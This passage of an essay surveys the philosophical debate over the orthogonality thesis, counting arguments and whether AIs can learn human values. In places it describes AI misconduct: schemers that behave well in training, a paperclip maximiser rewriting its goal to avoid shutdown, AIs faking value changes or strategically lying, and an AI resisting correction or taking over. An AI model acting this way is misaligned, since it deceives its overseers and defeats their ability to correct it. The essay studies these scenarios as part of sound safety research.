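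Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the idea that intelligence is purely about means as another choice of this kind. It encourages researchers to build machines that optimise their designers' goals and can't question them. If researchers counted the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence, they might build machines that could disagree with people about what is worth doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that choosing between these futures is a question of values.

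This is a good point about what to build, but it doesn't make a powerful planner with a bad goal any less possible. It may even be a reason to worry, since it suggests that the usual definition leads engineers to build such a planner. A machine that could reject its designers' goals would be safer only if its judgement was good. People who want an AI to accept correction would be particularly uneasy about one willing to overrule them.

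In support of the charge of equivocation, Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which presumably include ethics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read Bostrom as caring only whether a machine can match or outdo human intelligence as a means to an end. If they are right, he used "intelligence" in this narrow sense throughout.

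### Whether a realist can accept orthogonality

Orthogonality does contradict one position about morality, which Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism. This is the claim that what is right must, by definition, motivate every mind that understands it. He says that most modern internalists mean something milder, that a person who calls an act right is partly saying that it motivates *her*. He offers several options to someone who holds the universal version and is faced with the paperclip maximiser:

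- look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about such a machine
- deny that it is intelligent, however much it can build
- deny that it truly understands morality, even if it predicts perfectly what people will say and think about right and wrong
- reject orthogonality, and predict that the machine will be less capable than a mind without its defect
- conclude that nothing is right or wrong, since no moral argument moves every mind
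- stop claiming, as a prediction about real minds, that moral knowledge moves all of them

Only a hidden flaw or a loss of ability would make the machine less dangerous. Denying that it understands morality, like redefining intelligence, doesn't change what it does. Concluding that nothing is right or wrong is an overreaction, because that follows only if a true moral argument must persuade everyone, which is the claim in dispute.

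A moral realist can give up that claim and keep most of her view. She can still say that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks, that a superintelligence would know this, and even that it would have a decisive reason not to torture people. She no longer predicts that it will respond to that reason. The reader who objected to Bentham's Bulldog's essay explains how this is possible by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there are. A paperclip maximiser could have perfect procedural rationality and still be very bad at responding to reasons.

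Realism is therefore compatible with both the weak and strong forms of orthogonality. But dropping the claim about motivation doesn't show that the strong form is true, because the machine's indifference to morality might still make it worse at something else.

### Whether moral blindness has a practical cost

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, removing the second ability from a highly intelligent system could seriously damage its general problem-solving. Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so the weak form of the thesis could still be true, but if he is right, developers might usually get machines with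 good moral abilities.

Dung answers that Railton's evidence concerns moral abilities, whereas orthogonality concerns goals. A machine might need an excellent grasp of human ethics to predict or deceive people, and use it only for that. To undermine orthogonality, he says, one must show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without having certain final goals. He notes that engineers can already train systems to maximise almost any reward very well, but he leaves open whether this works for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

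Evidence from humans doesn't settle whether intelligence leads to better goals. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* asked an AI model how scores on an American college entrance test would correlate with people's answers to questions about doing good, and it predicted no meaningful positive link. But these were only predictions of what people would say about themselves. Psychopaths are also imperfect evidence for Railton's view, since whatever reduced their concern for others may have separately damaged their other abilities. An engineer who gave a machine different goals from the start might not damage its abilities.

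Intelligence and goals might also be partly connected. Häggström, developing a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. Orthogonality suggests that it could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order suggests that it would settle in only one place. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one for it to settle there.

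Another commenter pointed out that intelligence might lead to morality in the limit, but a machine just clever enough to disempower humanity could still be far from that limit. People who expect machines to outgrow bad goals therefore also have to show that machines would do so before they are able to disempower humanity.

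## The view that possible goals are not likely goals

Someone can doubt that intelligence leads to good goals and still think we can learn very little from the orthogonality thesis about the AIs people will build. The weak form would be true whether 99 per cent of real AIs turned out to be kind or none did.

### From "could" to "will"

Some critics accuse people who write about AI risk of moving between three claims without noticing:

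- A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal.
- There is a substantial chance that real AIs will have goals that are bad for people.
- Intelligence and goals are unrelated, so an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals and is almost certain to be bad for people.

Critics complain that writers defend the claim about possibility when challenged, then proceed as if they had established one of the other claims. A programmer could make a booking program look for the noisiest room by changing one sign, but we can't infer from that how many booking sites do this.

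The name of the thesis may encourage the mistake, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. In a critic's informal online poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied that intelligence and goals had no relationship or only an extremely weak one. But when the critic reworded the poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is possible. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is.

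Bostrom and Yudkowsky both define the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which AIs are possible, not which ones people will build, so the charge doesn't fit it. Bostrom does think it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than a humane one, but that claim about likelihood is separate from the thesis and needs its own evidence.

Armstrong's wording is more open to the charge. He concludes that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little, which could mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that all of them are about equally likely. His arguments support only the first reading. He also argues against an extreme view, that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals. Refuting it does not rule out the more moderate view that the goals of AIs vary but tend to cluster, as human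 goals do.

The critics accept that even a modest risk of disaster justifies some caution, but they think the risk might be low. Their best reason is that nearly all developers want AIs that don't harm people, and such AIs might turn out to be no harder to build than others. But good intentions help only if developers can carry them out, and the complexity of value and Goodhart's Curse are reasons to think developers might fail.

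### Counting the possible goals

People often argue from possible goals to likely ones by counting. They say that far more possible goals are bad for people than good, so an AI will probably have a bad one unless we have some reason to expect otherwise.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a version of this argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed. That version concerns "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only because this will help them pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming must have fairly specific goals. There are therefore more possible schemers, which might suggest that training will usually produce one.

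Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a neural network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning a sum to every pair. If the network trains on 992 problems, about 10^430,096,561 of them get all 992 right, and almost all of these get most other problems wrong. By this count, we should expect the network to memorise its training problems and fail at the rest. In practice, networks trained like this generalise to new problems.

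Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that only memorise by rewarding them for doing badly on problems outside the training set. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, and their internal settings were often close to those of networks that do well on both. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, so its results can't be a random sample of all the networks that fit the examples.

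The post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a more general objection using a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how she picks it:

- If she picks both ends at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
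- If she picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If she picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the chance is 1/4.

How likely a "random" AI is to be friendly depends on the process that produces it, so the question has no answer until that process is specified. Some arguments conclude that AI is unlikely to be friendly because few possible goals are friendly. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares them to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found working proteins because so few of the possible ones work. Neither natural selection nor training works by picking whole proteins or goals at random.

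A commenter on the post about Bertrand's paradox replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling, unless someone built in detailed information about what people want. The post's author answered that most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution easily produces clever animals with legs. The author granted that counting provides some evidence, but said the evidence is weaker the more the counting differs from how developers train AIs.

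This seems right, because the count shows how strongly training has to favour good goals. Suppose that only ten of a million possible goals are good for people. An AI given a goal at random would get a good one once in 100,000 times. If training made each good goal 100,000 times as likely as each bad one, the AI would be about as likely to get a good goal as a bad one. Counting doesn't show whether training does this, but it is a reason to ask someone who expects a good result how training achieves it.

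Belrose and Pope's parody has a further weakness. People once had good reason to worry that networks would memorise their training examples, and researchers did a lot of work to prevent it. They could detect memorisation easily by testing a network on new problems, but a schemer would pass such a test because it would behave well whenever it thought it was being tested. Success at preventing memorisation is therefore only limited evidence that training will prevent scheming.

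Both sides need evidence about training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares provide none for their prediction that AIs will have alien preferences. According to the essay, they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

### The cost of a replaceable goal

The counting argument is more persuasive if we picture an AI as a general planner that would work just as well if its goal were swapped for another. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a system. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that keeping goals completely separate from abilities is inefficient, because the system has to learn things that don't matter for its present goal in case they matter for another.

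A taxi driver has to know the whole city because her next passenger might want to go anywhere. A commuter needs only one route, which she can learn quickly and follow without much thought. Many systems trained by trial and error are more like the commuter. They produce the next action directly instead of searching through plans. This takes much less computation, but they may do badly if someone changes what they are rewarded for.

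This is a problem for Armstrong's suggestion that programmers could take a working AI and replace its utility function, since many AIs might not have one to replace. The weak form of orthogonality is unaffected, because it requires only that some design exists for each goal. The commuter could have learned a route to somewhere terrible, and a paperclip maximiser would not need the flexibility to pursue other goals. Separation is also a matter of degree, and an AI that has to do thousands of different jobs would benefit more from being like the taxi driver.

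Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that an explicit objective inside an AI would determine its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the language model suggests enough plans, the second program might pick one that keeps cleaning the operating room and never operates. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because it has learned only simple features of safe and risky plans.

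Here Goodhart's Curse produces a useless result instead of a cunning one, which supports the view that a bad objective need not lead to a takeover. But the example depends on a judge that can't assess consequences. A system that could predict the effects of its plans and scored them by those effects might score blackmail above cleaning.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agent's goals are not independent of its intelligence. According to her "obliqueness thesis", an agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents need not end up with the same values. She denies that a mind divides neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same.

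One of her arguments is that preferences should become more consistent as intelligence increases. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Berlin, and Berlin to Rome. A dealer could charge the traveller a small fee for each swap and keep going round in circles until the traveller ran out of money. An intelligent agent has a reason to remove inconsistencies like this, whereas a simple agent may lack the computing power to find them. This connection is real, but it restricts the structure of an agent's goals much more than their content, since wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent.

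Taylor's argument from changing concepts is stronger. A goal has to refer to things in the agent's picture of the world, and learning can change that picture. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. Paperclips do exist, but an AI that thought in terms of some future physics would still have to decide which arrangements of matter counted as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts and suspects there isn't one. A reader replied that the failure of a few attempts is weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

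Taylor also argues that we may not be able to separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its choices. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow. She can stock either umbrellas, which earn 10 if it rains, or sun hats, which earn 8 if it's sunny. Umbrellas have an expected value of 5 and hats 4, so she stocks umbrellas. A second shopkeeper thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine but cares only half as much about money she earns on rainy days. For her, umbrellas have an expected value of 3.3 and hats 2.7, so she stocks umbrellas too. Beliefs change with intelligence, and Taylor infers that values probably do too, since a change in one can be offset by a change in the other without affecting what the agent does. She regards this as one of her weaker arguments. The two shopkeepers might still differ in ways we could discover by examining their brains.

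These arguments mostly concern the strong form of orthogonality. If they are right, some combinations of goal and intelligence are more natural than others, and an agent with a less natural one might be harder to build. No one knows how much harder. Taylor estimates that values are within about 3 degrees of complete convergence, but admits that it isn't clear what this number measures. One reader thought the angle was closer to 60 degrees.

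Obliqueness doesn't make AI safe, and Taylor doesn't claim that superintelligences will be good. Obliqueness might even make the designers' task harder, because they couldn't give an AI today's human values and expect those values to stay the same as it became more intelligent. She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current is as foolish as letting go of the wheel. As another reader pointed out, if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to us, it still matters a lot which superintelligences people build.

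### Land and the selection argument

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that values converge on intelligence itself. He regards drives such as self-preservation, which Bostrom treats as means, as the only real final goals. In his view, every final value in nature began as a means and was then exaggerated, as when people enjoy sweet food for its own sake. Intelligence improves every other means, so he expects an AI that seeks it for its own sake to outcompete one that seeks it for some other purpose.

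Land also changes the story of Gandhi and the murder pill. In his version, the pill will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land thinks refusing it means trusting something other than thought. His argument isn't convincing, because Gandhi could think carefully and decide that the risk of becoming a murderer was too great.

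A more careful April 2026 restatement of Land's view accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence might not care about people at all. But it predicts that agents with goals like paperclips will tend to lose to agents that value intelligence and capability for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser would have to work out again what a paperclip was whenever its understanding of physics changed, and rivals without such a goal would avoid this extra work. The restatement also argues that because human drives for status and exploration have led to space rockets and abstract mathematics, we shouldn't expect a superintelligent mind to keep pursuing a narrow goal.

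Nobody knows how large this disadvantage would be. Yudkowsky answered a similar worry by arguing that making paperclips at the end of a long plan adds very little to the work of planning. There are several other replies even if the disadvantage is significant.

One reply is that the orthogonality thesis, in both its forms, is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. It doesn't say that every goal is equally likely to survive competition, and the people who make this reply think it obvious that some goals do better than others. This protects the thesis but makes it less relevant to today's AIs, because developers train them instead of designing them piece by piece. Anyone who uses the thesis to predict what training will produce can't dismiss evidence about selection by saying that the thesis is only about design.

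A dominant agent might also escape selection. An AI with a foolish goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent rivals from arising. Defenders of Land's view reply that even the British Empire at its height didn't escape competition, and that an agent in control of everything would still have to repair itself, manage its successors and deal with surprises. These are good reasons for it to remain intelligent, but it could do so in order to make paperclips.

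Another objection in the restatement is that it would be odd for an AI to be clever enough to conquer the world and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI might notice and not mind, just as people who know that their love for their children is a product of evolution don't love them any less.

Finally, the goals that selection favours need not be good for people. An AI that wanted more intelligence for its own sake might use the Earth to build computers, and we would be no better off than if it had made paperclips. Land welcomes such an outcome, but most people would not. If the selection argument succeeds, it changes our prediction of what an indifferent AI would want, but it gives us little reason to fear that AI less.

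### Changing a goal to gain an advantage

Miller and colleagues describe another way for an AI's surroundings to shape its goals. An AI usually has reason to keep its goal, but it may change that goal if the change serves the old one, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of what it values.

In their opening story, a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, because it will make more paperclips that way than if they switch it off. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

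Other changes would be less welcome. Suppose an AI has to split $100 with someone else, and neither gets anything unless they agree. If the AI makes itself hate any deal that gives it less than $80, and the other side can see this, the AI will probably get $80. If two AIs both did this to themselves, they couldn't agree on a split, and neither would get anything.

Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong and destroy it if he knows it is weak. If he isn't sure, he will only raid the fields. An AI that could never lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so the attacker could infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, the honest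 AI loses 50 on average. An AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses only 10, because nobody believes what it says about the castle.

How far an AI changes its goals depends on its rivals. If it has a few powerful rivals, it will probably make some changes, and a more intelligent AI will make different ones because it understands the situation better. If many equally matched AIs are competing to survive, each may have to give up nearly all its original goals to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. They might all end up with almost the same goals, unless they could agree to limit the competition.

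Miller and colleagues present these as exceptions to orthogonality. They use "strong" and "weak" in their own way. They reject the strong thesis, that almost any goal and level of intelligence can go together in every environment, but keep the weak thesis, which is only that they can in some environments.

They also say that orthogonality applies fully to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, because it has nobody to impress. People worried about extinction fear this kind of AI most. An AI that still needed people would have a reason to become more trustworthy, but an even better reason to fake the change or to hide a mechanism that would later restore its old goal. The argument is reassuring only if people can check that the change is real and permanent.

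### Values as a guide to what matters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that real intelligence can't work without values. Animals evolved to notice what matters for their survival, such as food and danger, and to ignore most of the rest. A bitter taste is both a prediction that a berry may be poisonous and a reason to spit it out. Knowledge and values evolved together, and he thinks neither would be much use without the other.

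Heylighen supports this with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's countless consequences are worth considering. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, far too many for any computer to examine, and the real world is much less restricted than a chessboard. He concludes that an AI which judged everything by a single final goal would never finish planning, and that the usual stories about paperclip maximisers are therefore wildly implausible.

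The chess example, however, counts against his argument. Chess programs use rules or learned judgement to decide which moves to explore, and they beat the best human players with winning as their only goal. An AI does need some way to tell what is relevant, but what is relevant to making paperclips may have little to do with human welfare. A dangerous AI would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it, which doesn't require finding the best possible plan or foreseeing every obstacle.

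Heylighen's argument is better when he applies it to language models, which learn what is relevant from human writing. He thinks they also pick up human values from it. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would therefore look for better machines and materials and would never suggest using human bodies. He puts the chance of that suggestion at zero, except perhaps for a model that had read the debate about paperclip maximisers. This is overconfident, because people also write about murder and fraud, and a model can learn to describe a crime as well as to condemn it. But he identifies a specific process that would make humane goals more likely than their share of possible goals.

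Heylighen doesn't expect this to protect people from every kind of AI. If AI agents could copy themselves with small variations, selection would favour the ones that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might then compete with people for electricity, and he advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

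## The view that human values can be learned closely enough

The complexity thesis implies that a description of human values must be long, but not that people must write it themselves. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in photographs, but programs learn to recognise them from examples. Some people think machines can learn human values in much the same way, and that any remaining errors would be mild.

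Yudkowsky warned early on that learning from examples can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Magical Categories* he retells a story, which he never managed to trace to a source, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted all the training photographs correctly. In the usual ending, it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days. That rule fitted the training photographs as well as the intended one did, but it was useless for spotting tanks.

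### What MIRI said about specifying values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have overturned part of MIRI's case for expecting alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want, to be hard. He distinguishes three things that an AI's makers might achieve:

- The AI understands human values, in the sense that it can predict what people would approve of.
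- The makers have an explicit function, which they can consult, that says how good any outcome is.
- The AI cares about that function, meaning that it acts to bring about outcomes that score well.

An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its makers would still have no function to consult. Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people. He claims that MIRI expected it to be hard both to obtain the function and to make an AI care about those values.

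Several of the texts that Barnett quotes support him. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said that the serious question was "how we can ensure that the objectives we've specified are correct". An Arbital entry describes the ideal as a function that, given all the physical facts about the world, would return "our true intended notion of value V". According to the entry, as of 2017 no formal proposal for arriving at such a function had survived criticism.

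Barnett thinks the language model GPT-4 came close to providing one. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what its users meant even when they had said something slightly different. He expected its successors to judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an ordinary person, and he thinks that is reliable enough. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, "all the judgments you would make" are those of an ordinary son who wants his mother rescued. Yudkowsky has also said that by alignment he means getting an AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not one that settles moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

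On this view, the complexity of value shows that an AI should learn human values instead of getting a finished list of them from a programmer, but it doesn't show that alignment is hard.

### The reply that the difficulty was always caring

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had not, at any time since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything into an AI's preferences. Complexity makes this harder, he argued, because an unreliable method that might manage to put in a single bit of information has to put in something long and intricate. He compared better predictions of human judgement to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but progress on bearings shouldn't make anyone more hopeful about perpetual motion.

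The earlier texts also support him. The abstract of Soares's paper says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, says that designers must do more than "construct systems that are smart enough to figure out the intended goals". The agenda compares such systems to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives.

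So MIRI consistently separated understanding human values from caring about them, but it also presented the choice of objective as a serious problem in its own right. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly designing a good process for learning values and connecting the result properly to the part of the system that chooses actions. Barnett is right that these are two jobs, and a reader of the talk could reasonably have concluded that designing the learning process was very hard.

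His claim that GPT-4 nearly does the first job is weaker. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's example of an AI told to produce smiles was about goals that work well under weak optimisation and break down under strong optimisation, not about machines being bad at English. GPT-4's advice to a user with a flat tyre on the way to the maternity ward shows that the model can judge familiar cases, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a much more powerful system searched for the outcome that GPT-4 would rate most highly.

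MIRI was wrong about the timing, however. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had predicted such fluent language models so early. Several commenters thought this mattered a great deal, because people can now use a machine's grasp of human concepts before any machine is dangerous, for example by making a system reason in readable English. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a small reason for optimism, but thought the opacity of neural networks was a much larger reason for pessimism.

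### Calling GPT to ask what is good

One participant in the same discussion restated the disagreement in terms of length. If human values take a long description, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by luck. But a program can now specify them roughly with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side.

A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and know almost nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. These advantages are real, but they don't make the AI act on the answer.

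A short description of human values also helps less than it seems if training tends to produce whichever goal is simplest to describe. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with a better model of the world needs fewer bits to pick out anything in it, including goals nobody wants it to have. Suppose that picking out human values takes 50 bits and picking out "whatever people reward" takes 40, and that each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. Training is then 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely to produce the second goal as the first. If the AI learns more about the world and both descriptions become 20 bits shorter, the ratio stays the same.

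### Whether training corrects bad goals

Yudkowsky expects AIs to acquire understanding more easily than good goals. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says that reality "hits back" at an AI with a false belief, because its predictions fail, but not at a goal that leads to good behaviour in every training case and bad behaviour elsewhere. Someone who is hopeless at psychology probably reasons badly in a way that will show up in other subjects, but a callous person can still be an excellent astronomer.

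An objector in the discussion of Barnett's essay replied that developers decide what training punishes. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Training also teaches finer distinctions as it continues. A system that had learned never to lie would be penalised for refusing to lie to Nazis, and would have to learn the exception.

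The reply to this was a thought experiment about an AI whose makers want it to produce as much diamond as possible. Suppose the AI instead wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamond is the best way to get what it wants, perhaps because it has worked out what its makers hope for. It would behave exactly like an AI that wanted diamond, so training would reward the two equally. The thought experiment shows that an AI with the wrong goal could survive training, but not that training is likely to create one.

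Good answers to moral questions are also weak evidence about what happens inside a system. One commenter imagined a program that simulated the physics of the whole world in enough detail to predict what a person would say about any dilemma. It would do at least as well as GPT-4, but nothing inside it would correspond to the idea of a good outcome, so its makers would have no such concept to connect to an AI's goals. GPT-4 may well be different. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. That is a fair challenge to people who confidently say it doesn't care. Only experiments on trained models can do much to answer that question.

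### Answers to dilemmas and the values behind them

Soares raised a different difficulty in his replies to Barnett. He predicts a bad future even if engineers found GPT-4's concept of morality inside the network and made a powerful AI pursue it, because what people say about dilemmas is only a sign of what they value. An AI could find out whether it was pursuing what people say or what they value by constructing a situation that looked wonderful to its judges but wasn't. He also thinks people don't have a ready-made concept of what the long-term future should be like, the way they have one of trees. What someone would value in a very strange future depends on how she would reflect and settle her inner conflicts.

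Much of the argument depends on what "human values" means. Barnett mostly uses the term for the judgements people make when asked, which GPT-4 reproduces well. Soares and Yudkowsky mostly mean what people would endorse after reflecting for a very long time, and nobody has a record of that for a model to learn from.

Barnett thought this standard was too high. It seemed unreasonable to him to expect a machine to say what is worth optimising for if ordinary people can't, and he asked Soares to name something people could do that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could specify what is worth optimising for indirectly, by telling an AI to work out what they would want on reflection. He thought that pointing the AI at a language model's concept of a person would be considerably worse, because small flaws in the model's representation of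 how people reflect would grow into large differences in the result. As a test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and checking whether it produced the indirect approach unaided.

Soares also said that choosing the right target was a fairly small part of the problem. He has estimated that aiming an AI at any chosen target, even one as simple as diamond, accounts for more than 80 per cent of the difficulty. On that estimate, the complexity of human values mainly affects the rest. Barnett's narrower conclusion, that complexity alone is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, is therefore easier to defend than his advice that MIRI should become more optimistic.

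### What behaviour alone can't reveal

There is a limit to what a machine can learn about people's values by watching them, however long it watches. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set it out in 2018. What a person does depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Suppose that a traveller always books the hotel beside the motorway. Here are some possible explanations:

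- She wants quiet, but she is bad at judging hotels.
- She wants noise, and she chooses well.
- She has no preference, and she books from habit.

If each explanation predicts the same choice in every situation she could face, no amount of watching her choose will show which is right.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here.

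1. Call the complete rule for her behaviour π, and suppose that the shortest program for it is *K* bits long.
2. Any explanation that combines her wants with her way of choosing has to reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter than *K* bits.
3. One explanation is barely longer than *K*. It says that what she wants is to do whatever π prescribes, and that she is perfect at getting what she wants. On this account she has never made a mistake.
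4. Reversing both halves gives another explanation of nearly the same length, on which she wants to do the opposite of what π prescribes and fails every time.
5. The true explanation has to separate her mistakes from her real preferences. That is extra information, so the true explanation is probably longer than these absurd ones.

A learner therefore needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from the behaviour itself. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake. Human writing is full of regret, blame and advice, which makes it a much better source than a bare record of choices. Writing is behaviour too, so a developer still has to assume that "I wish I'd booked the quiet one" reports a real preference. But that assumption is easy to state, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

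The result shows that a machine can't recover people's values from their conduct without assumptions about them, but it is a weak reason to think that values can't be learned at all. Learning them is harder when people disagree about what to assume, as with an addict who says she is happy as she is, or someone whose preferences the AI has already changed.

### Learned errors and missing items

According to the fragility thesis, an AI that learns human values with some errors could still produce a future with almost no value. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's observation that the usual examples leave out a whole value, which is a rather specific way of being slightly wrong.

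A person who defines a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, and every face drawn from the definition would then lack them. A program that has learned from thousands of photographs makes other kinds of mistake, such as a slightly odd ear, but most of its pictures are obviously faces. An AI that learned about flourishing from many examples might likewise get some details wrong without omitting consciousness altogether. Stories about an AI given an incomplete description of human values may also make hand-written descriptions seem worse than they need to be, because they involve one careless person working for an afternoon. A hundred people working for a hundred years would presumably leave out much less.

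Grace also questions whether the errors would be permanent. A small error in an AI's values destroys nearly everything of value only if that AI takes over the world and keeps its values for good. If AIs instead become a growing part of a world in which people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the AIs gain influence. Suppose that AIs make 1 per cent of important decisions today and that their share doubles every year, reaching half in a little under six years. If their values start out 10 per cent wrong, by some suitable measure, and people halve the error every year, it will have fallen to about 0.2 per cent by then. If each halving takes five years, the error will still be about 4.6 per cent.

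Nobody knows the real figures, but the problem is familiar. Companies, political parties and many individuals already pursue aims somewhat at odds with everyone else's, and laws and social pressure repeatedly correct them. It isn't obvious that imperfect AIs would make this worse. The defenders answer that a sufficiently capable AI would have reason to prevent people from correcting it, so correction might stop before the error was small enough.

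They answer the point about faces by saying that a program producing typical faces isn't optimising very hard. If it searched instead for the image that a face detector scored highest, it might return a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. Carlsmith bases the general argument on extremal failure, in which a proxy stops correlating with true value once a search reaches extreme options. If the correlation disappears completely, we should expect the top-scoring option to be about as valuable as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to anyone.

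Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement would disappear. In the earlier example of a world with 1,000 settings whose ideal levels are all slightly wrong, the agreement never disappears, however hard the optimiser works. Extreme optimisation is therefore an answer to Grace only if learned values contain errors that a search can exploit. Adversarial examples are a good reason to suspect that they do, at least in current neural networks.

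### Whether people are fragile to one another

Carlsmith points out that this general argument should apply to people as well as machines. If slightly different values lead to worthless outcomes under extreme optimisation, that should also be true when the values belong to another person. Some of his friends would be content with the endless repetition or the simulated lives that Yudkowsky regards as empty. If value is that fragile, these friends are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

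Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share stations across a city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Nearly every system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor. But a classical utilitarian with unlimited power would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure might each regard the other's perfect universe as a waste. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so even two people who are selfish in the same way want different things.

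The obvious reply is that people have similar brains and upbringings, and would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares has described early AIs as a tangle of parts whose eventual goals will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts, which sounds a lot like people. The argument can even be extended to a single life. Reading a book or falling in love may slightly change someone's values, so by this standard she could trust only her present self with the future.

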